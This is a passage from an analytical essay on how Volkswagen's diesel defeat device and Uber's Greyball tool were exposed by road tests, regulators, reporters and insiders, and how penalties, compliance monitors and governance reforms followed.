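Job mobility is a plausible explanation for the difference. A software engineer who fell out with Uber could find another employer in San Francisco without moving house. A diesel specialist in Wolfsburg, a city founded around Volkswagen's factory, would have had far fewer choices and might have had to leave. But some of the Times's sources on Greyball still worked for Uber and risked losing their jobs. A Volkswagen employee could also have written anonymously to the EPA. The writer might still have been identified, because few people knew the details, but any explanation based on fear of dismissal must also explain why nobody sent even an anonymous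 letter.

**Shared criminal exposure** probably mattered more. Many people who knew about Volkswagen's device had helped to build it, certify the cars or mislead regulators, so reporting it would have meant confessing. Fear of the legal consequences was one reason for the 2015 deletions. Uber's employees had less to fear because it was unclear whether Greyball broke any criminal law, and the federal inquiry never led to a public charge.

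The engineers who stayed silent in 2006 and 2007 probably believed they had done their duty once the head of the department had decided. Criminal exposure does not explain their silence in those years, because Volkswagen had not yet sold any of the cars in the United States and an engineer who had objected to the software had little to confess. A report to the EPA at that point would have ended a project but not cost the company billions of dollars. By the time the cars were on the road, the same engineers did have something to hide.

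Accounts of the scandal often attribute Volkswagen's silence to company culture. Engineers who were afraid to tell Winterkorn that a target was hard to meet were unlikely to tell him that the company was breaking the law. But Uber's internal channels were also poor, as Fowler's experience shows. Fear can explain why employees do not complain to the top, but not why Uber's employees went to outsiders and Volkswagen's did not. Volkswagen's employees may have been more loyal because many expected to spend their whole careers there, but no survey or set of interviews has tested this.

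Employees at the two companies may also have judged the wrongdoing differently. The trade term "cycle-beating" made Volkswagen's software sound like a familiar industry trick. The extra pollution was spread thinly over a whole country, so no engineer met anyone it had harmed. At Uber, Fowler described harm to herself, and MacGann spoke of drivers he had helped persuade. People may be more willing to disclose wrongs they have seen up close. Greyball does not fit this pattern well, because its victims were inspectors, and many Uber employees thought the taxi rules those inspectors enforced were unfair. This explanation is a guess, because the Times's sources did not give their motives in any published account.

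The law also differed. Germany had no general whistleblower statute during the diesel years. Its Whistleblower Protection Act took effect on July 2, 2023, almost eight years after the scandal broke (Franzen, 2023, *Das neue Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz (HinSchG)*). Before then, an employee fired for going to the authorities had to hope that a court would overturn the dismissal.

Legal protection does not seem to have been decisive, because Volkswagen's Michigan employees had some and also kept quiet. Daniel Donovan sued over his dismissal under the state's whistleblower law. He said he had tried to stop the deletions on his manager's orders and that the company feared he would alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2016). His dispute began only after the EPA made the case public.

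### The Crafter and Grand California managers

A current dispute shows what the new German law does for Volkswagen's employees. According to the Whistleblowing Monitor, two senior managers reported alleged problems with the Crafter van and the Grand California, a motorhome based on it, including carcinogenic substances and incomplete documentation. They say Volkswagen then denied them promotions.

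A Volkswagen test report that the broadcaster ZDF obtained partly supports the concern about the motorhome. Levels of formaldehyde, styrene and benzene inside the vehicle were several times the guideline values, and the fumes came from the fiberglass roof. Volkswagen apparently did not tell customers this. In 2021 it gave them a leaflet that warned of odors and advised ventilating the vehicle, according to heise online's *VW Grand California with elevated pollutant levels for years*. The company replied that the concentrations fall steadily because the substances evaporate.

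Internal audit reports on the two models later reached the police and the media. Volkswagen accused the managers of passing on the reports without authorization and dismissed both men, and two sets of lawsuits followed.

In the first case, each manager claimed about €4 million in damages, mostly for the income and pension that an expected promotion would have brought. The labor court in Braunschweig dismissed the claims in June 2025, and the regional labor court for Lower Saxony rejected the appeals on May 29, 2026. According to the law firm Heuking's *LAG Lower Saxony Dismisses Damages Claims of Two Whistleblowers* (2026), the appeal court found that the managers had made their internal reports before the act came into force and had told their superiors instead of using the official reporting channel. It also found that they had not sufficiently shown that Volkswagen had retaliated, or that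 any retaliation had caused their losses. The case is now before the Federal Labor Court.

The second set concerned the dismissals. The Braunschweig court ruled that Volkswagen had missed the deadline for dismissing the managers without notice, but that its dismissals with notice were valid, so it owed them pay for the notice period. The court awarded one manager about €200,000 in September 2026 and the other about €300,000 in November, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gericht*. It also rejected Volkswagen's demands for about €380,000 in legal costs and for details of what the managers had reported. Volkswagen said it would appeal.

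The managers have won back pay but have so far lost their jobs and their claims for damages. Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2024* describes a culture "built on trust and integrity" that makes employees more willing to report misconduct, but an employee deciding whether to do so today might learn more from the court rulings.

The appeal court's point about reporting channels is directly relevant to the diesel case because the engineers who objected to the defeat device also went only to their supervisors. If the ruling stands, the act might not apply to an engineer who did the same today. The court has so far published only a press release, and Heuking warns against firm conclusions until the full reasoning appears or a higher court decides.

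### Programs that nobody exposed

The Volkswagen and Uber cases cannot show how likely a covert program is to leak, since both are known only because someone found them out. Nobody knows how many companies ran covert software that never became public. If insiders exposed five programs, those could be half of ten programs or one in 200 of a thousand, and someone who studied only the scandals could not tell which.

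Volkswagen was nearly missing from the record too. Its secret came out because outsiders measured its cars on the road, and without those measurements its employees might still be keeping it. The case shows that dozens of people can stay silent for years about a serious crime, but not how often they do.

Successful objections are also missing from the public record. If an engineer at another carmaker persuaded the head of engine development to reject a defeat device in 2006, there was no scandal and no court published the engineer's email. Volkswagen's engineers failed each time they objected, but that doesn't show that internal objections usually fail.

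The explanations are also hard to separate with only two companies. Volkswagen and Uber differed in country, industry, age, labor law and criminal risk, and almost any of these differences could account for the result. Researchers could get a better estimate by starting with covert programs found without an insider's help. For example, they could search every carmaker's engine software, as Contag and colleagues did for Volkswagen's, and count how many of the cheating companies an employee had already reported.

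## How road tests, regulators and reporters exposed the software

The exposure of Volkswagen's defeat device began with an attempt to show that diesels sold in the United States were clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted much more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. It wanted to test the US cars to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, as the engineers who did the work recalled in Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. The plan was reasonable because the American limit was much stricter and Volkswagen's cars had passed the American test.

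### The West Virginia study

The ICCT invited proposals in November 2012. A team at West Virginia University heard about the project from Horiba, which makes emissions instruments, and proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options. The ICCT awarded the team about $69,000.

The team had planned to test cars around the university and in northern Florida, but went to southern California to find suitable vehicles. There it could also use CARB's laboratory in El Monte to see how the same cars performed in the official test.

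*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team attached a hose to the tailpipe, measured the exhaust flow, and continuously analyzed the gases with instruments carried in the car. Engineers call this a portable emissions measurement system. The team first checked it against CARB's laboratory equipment by running one car on rollers with both connected. Over the federal test, the laboratory measured 0.018 grams of NOx per kilometer and the portable system measured 0.015. The limit was 0.043 grams per kilometer (0.07 grams per mile).

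The published study called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, but the team later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. It rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner. A scan of each car's engine computer found no fault codes. Between March and May 2013, the team drove the cars on set routes: a highway into Los Angeles, downtown streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a hilly road to Mount Baldy. Part of the Los Angeles route followed streets that the government had used in the 1970s to develop its city driving cycle.

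| Car | NOx treatment | Federal test in CARB's laboratory | Road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetta | NOx trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | Urea | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

The Department of Justice later wrote that the two Volkswagens had emitted up to about 40 times the NOx limit. That figure matches the Jetta's worst run, in San Diego, when it emitted 1.72 grams per kilometer against a limit of 0.043. The car was burning soot out of its filter during that run, which raises NOx emissions. On its other run over the same route, it emitted 1.24 grams per kilometer, about 29 times the limit.

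The conditions of the road tests could not explain such a gap. The instruments and two people made the Volkswagens about 10 percent heavier than in the laboratory, far too little to multiply their emissions by 15. The cars also started each route warm, which should have made their results better than in the federal test, which includes a cold start, when a diesel's exhaust treatment works worst.

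The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit, but it met the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control set to about 120 kilometers per hour.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that the trap was less effective than urea, and that the Passat might have too small a catalyst or inject less urea to make the supply last longer. The last guess was close to the truth, but they treated the low dose as an engineering choice. They also warned that three cars were too few to draw conclusions about diesels in general, but the BMW was a useful comparison because it used the same kind of treatment as the Passat and met the limit on most routes.

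### Why earlier European measurements exposed nobody

European researchers already had similar evidence. Thompson and colleagues cite work by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which had used portable instruments to measure diesel cars' emissions on test routes. On average, the cars emitted four to seven times the European NOx limit. The centre published these results in 2011, more than four years before the scandal broke.

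Four to seven times the European limit can't be compared directly with 35 times the American limit, because the European limit was higher. A diesel built to the Euro 5 standard could emit up to 0.18 grams per kilometer in the test. At four to seven times that limit, it would emit 0.72 to 1.26 grams, or about 17 to 29 times the American limit. A European car could therefore pollute as much on the road as the Jetta while exceeding its own limit by a much smaller multiple.

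Many cars also seemed to exceed the limit on the road, which suggested a flaw in the test. The gap between test and road results had a good technical explanation, since other researchers had found that urea treatment works poorly when the exhaust is too cool, as it often is in slow city traffic. A regulator who accepted this explanation had no reason to look for software.

The Commission responded by setting up a working group to improve the test. After two years of study, the group favored laboratory tests with randomly generated driving cycles and road tests with portable instruments. Either would have made it much harder for a car to recognize a test by its speed pattern. But the group was writing rules for future cars and did not have to explain why a particular car already on sale polluted so much.

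In October 2014, ICCT (2014) published road results for 15 diesels, covering 97 trips and about 6,400 kilometers, in what it called the most comprehensive report of its kind. Nearly all the European data came from members of the working group that was rewriting the test. They therefore had much of the evidence, but the software remained hidden for almost another year.

American regulators had less road data, because no rule required them to check cars on the road. They did test cars with at least 50,000 miles on them, but on rollers, where Volkswagen's software would recognize the test. Makers of heavy trucks already had to meet emissions limits in real driving.

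Officials had a precedent for suspecting Volkswagen in particular. Carder and colleagues point out that the EPA sued the company in 1974 over defeat devices in four models from 1973, and that the company settled for $120,000. But that case was more than 30 years old when Volkswagen applied to sell its new diesels, so it is understandable that officials did not think of it.

### CARB's questions and Volkswagen's answers

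The West Virginia team presented its data at a conference on real-world emissions at the end of March 2014 and delivered its final report in May. CARB was in a better position than the European working group to follow up on the results. Its own laboratory had tested both Volkswagens and passed them, so the agency could not blame the difference on the manufacturer's test data. It also had to decide every year whether Volkswagen could sell its next models in California.

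CARB, working with the EPA, ran further tests of its own and asked Volkswagen questions that, according to the Department of Justice, became "increasingly more specific and detailed". By then Volkswagen's supervisors had decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, so its employees needed a new explanation for each new question.

On October 1, 2014, Volkswagen employees gave CARB a presentation on the West Virginia results. When officials asked about the discrepancies, the employees blamed driving patterns and technical issues, among other things. These explanations were hard to dismiss at first because hills, traffic and exhaust temperature do affect a diesel's emissions, and the Passat had met the limit on a flat highway.

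Volkswagen also offered to change the software and hardware. In December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall that would have made the cars somewhat cleaner but left the defeat device in place. Offering a repair was risky for the company because CARB could test the repaired cars. If emissions stayed high, its technical explanation would look weaker and further questions would be harder to answer.

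CARB's strongest means of pressure was withholding approval of new models, which it first did with Audi's larger engine. On January 27, 2015, it told Volkswagen that it would not certify the 3.0-liter cars for model year 2016 until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem as the 2.0-liter cars. Audi employees told CARB on March 24 that the cars did not have the problem, and CARB approved them the next day.

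The threat failed because CARB had asked only for an assurance. The West Virginia team had not tested an Audi V6, so CARB had no road measurements that contradicted the answer. It did have road measurements for the 2.0-liter cars, and Volkswagen's assurances could not refute them.

In the summer, the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models with the 2.0-liter engine. Volkswagen's supervisors asked for a briefing, which took place on July 27. On August 5, two Volkswagen employees met a CARB official in Traverse City, Michigan, to discuss the emissions again but still did not mention the software.

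### The admissions of August and September 2015

The next meeting was on August 19 in El Monte, where CARB's laboratory had passed the two cars in 2013. The day before, supervisors approved a script for Volkswagen's representatives that kept the defeat device secret so that the company could get approval to sell the 2016 cars.

One employee ignored the script and told CARB that some of the 2.0-liter cars treated their emissions differently on rollers and on the road, the first time anyone at Volkswagen had told American regulators this. The admission was partial, but it showed CARB and the EPA that the difference came from the cars' design rather than driving patterns or faulty parts.

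On September 3, about 17 months after the West Virginia team presented its results, the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand (Supervisor D in the plea) met both agencies in El Monte and admitted that the company had installed a defeat device. Volkswagen had at first denied using the device, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18, and CARB sent Volkswagen a separate letter the same day. Both agencies opened investigations. The notice covered nearly half a million four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to Yacobucci's (2015) briefing for Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*.

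The agencies then stopped relying on Audi's assurance about the larger engine. On September 25, the EPA (2015) warned all manufacturers that it might test their cars with any driving cycles and conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use, as its regulations already allowed. CARB also developed a screening method that went beyond the standard cycles. In a November 2 letter to the company, it explained that it was especially interested in trying the method on the 3.0-liter cars because of the September admission (California Air Resources Board, 2015). It tested a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg.

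The EPA issued a second notice of violation on November 2, covering the 3.0-liter cars. Volkswagen replied the same day that it had installed no software in these engines "to alter emissions characteristics in a forbidden manner". Audi conceded 17 days later that one of its undisclosed controls was a defeat device. CARB had accepted Audi's word in March after a single presentation, but the new tests led to Audi's admission within about two months.

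### How the Times reported on Greyball

Nobody outside Uber measured Greyball before it became public. Portland's inspectors suspected evasion, but their evidence was a video of Erich England's failed sting and a sworn statement about four cancelled rides. Drivers could have caused either result simply by being nervous.

Mike Isaac's March 2017 story in The New York Times provided the missing explanation. His four sources, current and former Uber employees, asked for anonymity because the tools were confidential and they feared retaliation. They also provided documents, so the story depended less on their memories and motives. The video linked their account to a particular day and a named official, England. It could not prove that Uber had tagged him, but it showed what a tagged inspector would have experienced.

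Uber further strengthened the story by defending the program instead of denying that it existed, and within days it promised to stop using Greyball against regulators. Volkswagen's employees could spend more than a year offering technical reasons for a bad measurement, but Uber could hardly do the same because reporters already had a description of the tool and documents about it.

On the day the story appeared, Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wrote to the European Commission to ask whether it would investigate Greyball's legality. The following Monday, Portland's mayor, Ted Wheeler, and city commissioner Dan Saltzman announced an inquiry and gave the city's transportation bureau 30 days to examine both Uber and Lyft.

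### What Portland established

On March 15, Wheeler and Saltzman sent each company a list of questions and asked for a written promise never to use software to evade regulators. Lyft replied within two weeks that it had never used anything like Greyball.

Uber took longer. Its lawyers' first substantive answer, on April 7, left out much of what the city wanted. On April 11 the city told Uber that the answer was incomplete and repeated its requests. On April 21, seven weeks after the *Times* story, Uber admitted that it had tagged officials' accounts in December 2014 and gave its count of 29 refused ride requests. It also provided records showing that it had removed the tags by April 24, 2015, the day it began operating legally in the city. So the accounts had stayed tagged for four months after Uber suspended its service.

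The Portland Bureau of Transportation then tried to find out whether Uber or Lyft had evaded its officers after that date. By March 2017 it had carried out more than 3,500 field audits of taxis and ride-hailing cars, and it compared those done on the street, where officers relied on the app, with those done at the airport, where they did not. If a company was sending its best drivers to tagged officers, its drivers should have done better in the street audits.

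The bureau found that drivers in both places failed at similar rates and for similar reasons, and that their average age and length of service were similar. Customer complaints showed no pattern of cancelled rides or of neighborhoods that the companies refused to serve. The bureau concluded that it had no evidence of evasion after April 2015, but noted that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

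The comparison had two weaknesses. Customer ratings would have been the most direct sign that a company was choosing good drivers, but only Lyft provided historical ratings; Uber said it did not keep them. The comparison also covered only completed audits, so it could detect the selection of good drivers but not the refusal of rides. If Uber had shown an officer an empty map, there would have been no ride to audit. To find such refusals, the bureau would have needed to count failed requests and compare them with the experience of ordinary riders at the same time and place.

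Portland closed its investigation in September 2017 without finding further wrongdoing, according to Willamette Week's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* (2017). An Uber spokesman told Fortune (2017) that the company was pleased. The city had by then confirmed what the *Times* reported about its inspectors, but the account of how Greyball worked still came mainly from the newspaper's sources.

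### Measurement and leaks

The West Virginia team's road tests showed how much a Volkswagen polluted, and anyone with similar instruments could repeat them, but the tests could not show why. Volkswagen was therefore able to keep offering false explanations, and it took an employee's disclosure to establish the cause. Independent researchers reconstructed the code only later. Insider testimony let the *Times* describe Greyball's method at once, but the paper had no figures for how often Uber used it. The only official count came from Uber.

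Volkswagen's software was designed around a narrow prediction of how regulators would test cars. Ordinary driving made a car use its road settings, so the team could measure its road emissions without knowing that a defeat device existed. More realistic testing would not have exposed Greyball, because the tag stayed with the inspector's account. An inspector would have had to suspect that Uber treated accounts differently before thinking to compare a tagged account with an untagged one.

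Luck played a large part in exposing Volkswagen. One of the engineers, Thiruvengadam (2019), wrote in a later presentation that "serendipity played a major role". Two of the three cars happened to be Volkswagens, and the move to California brought in CARB's laboratory. The team also chose routes with hills and city traffic, where the Passat performed worst. The ICCT was looking for good news about American diesels, so a less careful team might have blamed the results on faulty cars. Without this luck, another group with portable instruments could still have found the same thing later, since anyone could buy the cars.

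The *Times* needed a different kind of luck, because someone who knew about Greyball had to be willing to talk. Another reporter could not repeat the work by renting a car. The *Times* was also lucky to have the 2014 video, though Isaac could probably have published without it, since most of the story came from sources and documents.

The West Virginia team and the *Times* benefited from not needing the companies' permission to investigate. The team could rent a Jetta without telling Volkswagen why, and Uber did not control its employees' conversations with the *Times*. Regulators relied more on the companies. CARB had to ask Volkswagen to explain its software, Portland had to ask Uber for its records, and both at first received false or incomplete answers.

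Regulators' power to refuse approval was essential in the Volkswagen case. Without the threat to the 2016 models, the company could have gone on proposing fixes, and the West Virginia study might have remained one more report of high diesel emissions. CARB's experience with Audi shows that this power was not enough without measurements that a false answer could not explain.

The *Times* had no regulatory power over Uber when it exposed Greyball. Such power mattered only afterward, when Portland wanted details. Uber had operated there without a permit in December 2014, but by 2017 it had one that the city could threaten to revoke, and it produced figures on 29 rides after the city's second letter. The city could compare four of those rides with one inspector's sworn account of cancellations, but it had no independent record of the other 25.

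## Penalties, monitors and reforms after exposure

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in a Detroit federal court on March 10, 2017: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. Six weeks later the court accepted the plea agreement, which carried a $2.8 billion fine and three years of probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. No authority has publicly fined Uber for Greyball. Uber came closest to paying for it in 2024, when it agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle a group lawsuit by Australian taxi and hire-car drivers and operators over its unlicensed launch there.

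### How prosecutors arrived at the fine

US sentencing guidelines tie a company's fine to the harm it caused. The Department of Justice put the loss at about $8.5 billion, after halving its estimate because either side might have lost a contested hearing. It then scored Volkswagen's culpability, adding points for obstruction and removing some for cooperation. The final score required multiplying the loss by two to four, which gave a fine range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion.

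Prosecutors took about 20 percent off the guideline minimum for cooperation, leaving about $13.7 billion. They then subtracted the $11 billion Volkswagen had already agreed to pay to customers and into a fund for reducing NOx. That left close to $2.8 billion, about a sixth of the minimum. Volkswagen got the discount even though it had not volunteered the fraud and its remediation, in the department's words, "remains incomplete". It had, however, told prosecutors that its employees had deleted documents.

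The fine was therefore the smaller part of the cost. The main federal sums, as listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, come to about $20 billion:

| Agreement | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement on the 2.0-liter cars, June 2016 | $14.7 billion | The cars on the road and the environmental harm |
| Settlement on the 3.0-liter cars, December 2016 | $1 billion | The same |
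| Criminal fine, January 2017 | $2.8 billion | The three felonies |
| Civil penalty, January 2017 | $1.45 billion | Clean Air Act and customs claims |
| Financial penalty, January 2017 | $50 million | Alleged violations in selling securities backed by car loans and leases |

That is about $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars, more than many of them cost new. The Associated Press (2020) reported that by September 2020 Volkswagen had paid more than $33 billion in fines and settlements over the scandal.

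### Choosing and instructing the monitor

The plea also put Volkswagen under a compliance monitor for three years. The company nominated three candidates and could state a preference, but the Department of Justice made the choice and could reject all three and ask for others. Volkswagen promised not to employ the monitor or his firm for two years after his term ended, so he could not expect a job in return for a friendly report. The department picked Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general. He also served, at Volkswagen's expense, as independent auditor under a separate civil agreement with the EPA, the *Third Partial Consent Decree*.

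As monitor, Thompson had to assess whether Volkswagen's compliance program would prevent further fraud and environmental violations, and whether the Management Board was committed to it. He did not have to examine every part of the business, and he could rely on the company's own audits if he trusted their quality. The monitorship excluded Porsche, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team* notes, although the diesel Porsche Cayenne had a defeat device.

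Volkswagen had to give Thompson access to any documents, facilities and employees he reasonably requested within that mandate. The main exception was legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. If Volkswagen withheld something and could not reach an agreement with Thompson, it had to describe the material to the Department of Justice in general terms and give the legal basis for withholding it. The department could then request the material, but the agreement gave Thompson no power to overrule a claim of privilege.

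The reports he wrote as monitor went to the Management Board and the prosecutors and stayed confidential, partly because publication might have discouraged employees from cooperating. Volkswagen had 150 days to carry out the recommendations in his first report, or 60 days to object and propose an alternative. The civil agreement required Volkswagen to publish the reports he wrote as auditor in English and German, so the public knows much more about that work.

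The agreement let Thompson learn about past violations from information Volkswagen provided, but he was not supposed to conduct his own inquiry into them. This limit was sensible, since prosecutors in two countries were still investigating individuals and a parallel inquiry could have interfered with their cases. But it meant that he could recommend holding executives accountable without having a mandate to find out which of them were responsible.

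### What Volkswagen had to change

Besides creating the Management Board seat for legal and compliance matters, Volkswagen had to meet the requirements of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017), which reached down to individual engine programs:

- **Separate testing.** Employees who tested cars for certification could no longer belong to the organization that developed them. A separate certification group had to choose the test cars, control access to them and check that they matched the cars in production.
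- **Rules for software.** Volkswagen had to put into practice its "Golden Rules", a handbook from January 2016 on how to develop engine software, test cars and escalate problems to a product safety committee. An internal audit had to check within a year whether the procedures worked.
- **Road tests.** For model years 2017 to 2019, Volkswagen had to test a third of its certified vehicle groups each year with portable instruments like those the West Virginia team had used. An independent firm had to test two more groups a year, on public roads and by its own methods.
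- **Whistleblowing.** Internal policies had to treat violations of US environmental law as serious violations, and Volkswagen had to report to the Department of Justice on every alert about them.

Separate testing directly addressed the failure of 2006, when the head of engine development had ruled on objections to his own project. The road tests were the most robust of the four measures because they did not depend on anyone's honesty about the software. The testers drew each car at random from production and had to drive it in conditions the federal test did not cover. But the tests were limited because one car represented a whole vehicle group, and American law set no road emissions limit that a car had to meet for certification. They were useful because they gave regulators and the public measurements that Volkswagen would have to explain.

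In September 2017, regulators at the EPA and CARB rejected Volkswagen's planned repair for Passats with manual gearboxes, after approving one for the automatic version.

### Thompson's reviews, 2017 to 2020

Thompson published his first audit in August 2018. It recorded 176 corrective actions for Volkswagen from 2017 and 240 from 2018 but gave no details, according to Reuters' *U.S. monitor seeks more transparency from VW over emissions* (2018).

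The clearest sign of resistance was a dispute over information that Volkswagen withheld, citing legal privilege and privacy rights. Thompson disagreed with some of these claims, and the company promised to improve. DW's *VW auditor* (2018) reports that he had also criticized it for replacing too few people. NAFUSA's *Thompson Report* (2018) quotes him telling reporters that an organization's willingness to hold its top executives accountable was a cornerstone of any compliance effort. Hiltrud Werner, who then held the new board seat, said it would take until 2025 to put integrity on an equal footing with profitability.

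Later in 2018, Thompson said that both sides had "a lot of work to do before certification" and that his team would now test whether the new procedures worked, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Still a 'lot of work to do' for VW after diesel scandal*. He delivered confidential reports in March 2018, February 2019 and November 2019, according to Volkswagen's *Independent monitor*. In October 2019 the company asked for and received 90 more days to test its programs, according to Reuters' *VW gets more time from US, auditor to comply with diesel settlement* (2019). The extension suggests that Volkswagen was not ready on schedule, though it may have wanted more time for testing even if it was confident of passing.

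Thompson's third audit, in June 2020, found no new violations of the civil settlements. On September 14, 2020, Volkswagen announced that he had certified its compliance program. By then it had adopted nearly 300 new or revised internal rules. In the company's announcement, Thompson called Volkswagen "a better organization today than it was three years ago" and said its success would require "continued vigilance".

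Volkswagen also accepted a second auditor in September 2019 under an agreement with the EPA, so that the US government would not exclude the company from public contracts. Volkswagen expected that arrangement to last three years, so some outside supervision was due to continue after Thompson left.

### The claims against Winterkorn and Stadler

In June 2021, Volkswagen settled its claims against two former leaders, Martin Winterkorn for €11.2 million and Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Audi, for €4.1 million. Insurers covering the executives' liability agreed to pay €270 million. The total was less than 1 percent of the scandal's cost, which Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) puts at more than €30 billion. No individual could have repaid the full cost, so the comparison does not prove that the payments were too low.

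Shareholders approved the deals in July 2021, but some sued. On September 30, 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice annulled their approval of the insurance settlement. Volkswagen had not told shareholders beforehand that it was also freeing most other executives from liability over the affair, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The court sent the settlements with Winterkorn and Stadler back to the appeal court in Celle, according to the law firm Oppenhoff (2025). Shareholders had not been able to ask about the two men's assets, so they could not judge whether Volkswagen had recovered as much as it realistically could.

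In 2026 Volkswagen put a revised insurance settlement of about €278 million to its shareholders and had them confirm the settlement with Winterkorn. A shareholders' association is challenging both votes. On October 14, 2026, the Celle court ruled that the approval of Stadler's settlement was ineffective, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). Autohaus' *Dieselskandal* reports that about €300 million in damage was attributed to Stadler, more than 70 times what he had agreed to pay.

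These rulings show that a company can use a settlement with two former leaders to release many others from liability, and that shareholders may not notice. They do not decide whether Winterkorn or Stadler owes more.

### The Holder report

Uber's first reform, in March 2017, was to ban its own use of Greyball against local regulators. No outside body checked that Uber enforced the ban everywhere. Portland's audit came closest but covered only one city.

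The larger review arose from a different matter, Susan Fowler's account of harassment. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, his colleague at the law firm Covington & Burling. Their team interviewed more than 200 people and reviewed more than three million documents. In June 2017 the board adopted all their recommendations and published them without the underlying findings.

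Holder and Albarrán's recommendations went well beyond harassment. They advised the board to move some of Travis Kalanick's responsibilities to other managers, appoint an independent chair, add independent directors, and create a committee to oversee ethics and culture. They also recommended strengthening internal controls and tying senior managers' pay partly to their conduct. They advised Uber to drop several of its official values, including "Always Be Hustlin'" and "Toe-Stepping", because employees had used some of them to justify bad behavior.

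They were assigned to review Uber's workplace, though, and their published recommendations do not discuss Greyball. Uber changed its governance without a public account of the deception. A stronger board might have stopped a similar tool in future, but the review did not establish who had approved Greyball or what the lawyers had known.

### Kalanick's exit and the end of extra votes

On the day Uber published the recommendations, Kalanick said he would take a leave of absence. A week later he resigned under pressure from five large investors, but he kept his seat on the board and his right to fill others. In September he used that right to appoint Ursula Burns and John Thain without the board's agreement.

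The board responded in October 2017 by voting to expand to 17 seats and to give every share one vote. Shares held by founders and early investors had previously carried ten votes each. The changes took effect in January 2018, when the Japanese company SoftBank completed a large investment, and Benchmark dropped its lawsuit against Kalanick. He left the board at the end of 2019.

This reform made it harder for one founder to control Uber's board. Volkswagen had no comparable reform, and the Porsche and Piëch families and Lower Saxony kept their voting power. Uber's change came from investors who were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted a more conventional company. Their interest in limiting Kalanick happened to match the public's interest in oversight, but the two might not have matched if Greyball had been the only issue, because the tool had helped Uber grow.

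### London's refusal

On September 22, 2017, Transport for London, which licenses the city's private-hire operators, refused to renew Uber's license. It held that Uber did not meet the legal standard of being "fit and proper" because of how the company reported serious crimes, obtained drivers' medical certificates, arranged their background checks and explained its use of Greyball.

The licensing authority did not have to prove that Uber had used the tool against its officers, which Uber denied. It was enough that Uber had not satisfactorily explained software that could block them. Uber had the burden of satisfying the authority to hold a license, whereas federal prosecutors would have had to prove that a crime had been committed.

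Uber kept operating while it appealed. At the hearing in June 2018, it conceded that the evidence at the time had justified the refusal, but argued that the company had since changed. The chief magistrate gave it a 15-month license with conditions that included regular independent reviews. In November 2019 the authority refused a longer license because unauthorized drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and made at least 14,000 trips. This was a serious safety failure, but Uber had not designed it to deceive officials. A court granted Uber a new license in 2020.

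### The concealed breach of 2016

In November 2016 two hackers emailed Uber to say that they had obtained data on its users. They had taken records on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 American driver's license numbers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had testified to the agency under oath ten days before the email.

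Sullivan did not tell the agency. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which rewards researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The federal complaint against Sullivan quotes messages in which Kalanick discussed handling the payment as a bug bounty. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. The FTC did not know about the new breach when it negotiated its 2017 settlement with Uber, and it had to expand the settlement in 2018.

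Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, learned of the breach in the fall of 2017. Uber fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November. It later paid $148 million to settle with the American states. In 2022 it admitted that its staff had hidden the breach from the FTC, and in return federal prosecutors agreed not to prosecute the company.

Sullivan was convicted in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. On appeal he argued, among other things, that the agreements with the hackers had authorized their access after the fact, so there had been no felony to conceal. The federal appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025. Because the case involved a security chief hiding facts from a regulator, it is the closest any Uber executive has come to being convicted of the kind of conduct Greyball involved.

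### Evidence that the reforms worked

Thompson certified that Volkswagen's program was "reasonably designed and implemented" to prevent and detect violations. Because he had broad access, his certification is stronger evidence than the company's own assurances. But he was judging procedures and could not establish that nobody would evade them, and outsiders cannot check his judgment against his confidential reports.

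The absence of a new emissions scandal is only limited evidence that Volkswagen's reforms have worked. The first defeat device stayed hidden for years, and Volkswagen stopped selling diesel cars in the United States after 2015, which removed its main reason for cheating there. The separate certification group has probably made another scheme harder to carry out, because more people would now have to take part. It is less certain that employees would report one, since Volkswagen dismissed the two managers who had raised concerns about the Crafter.

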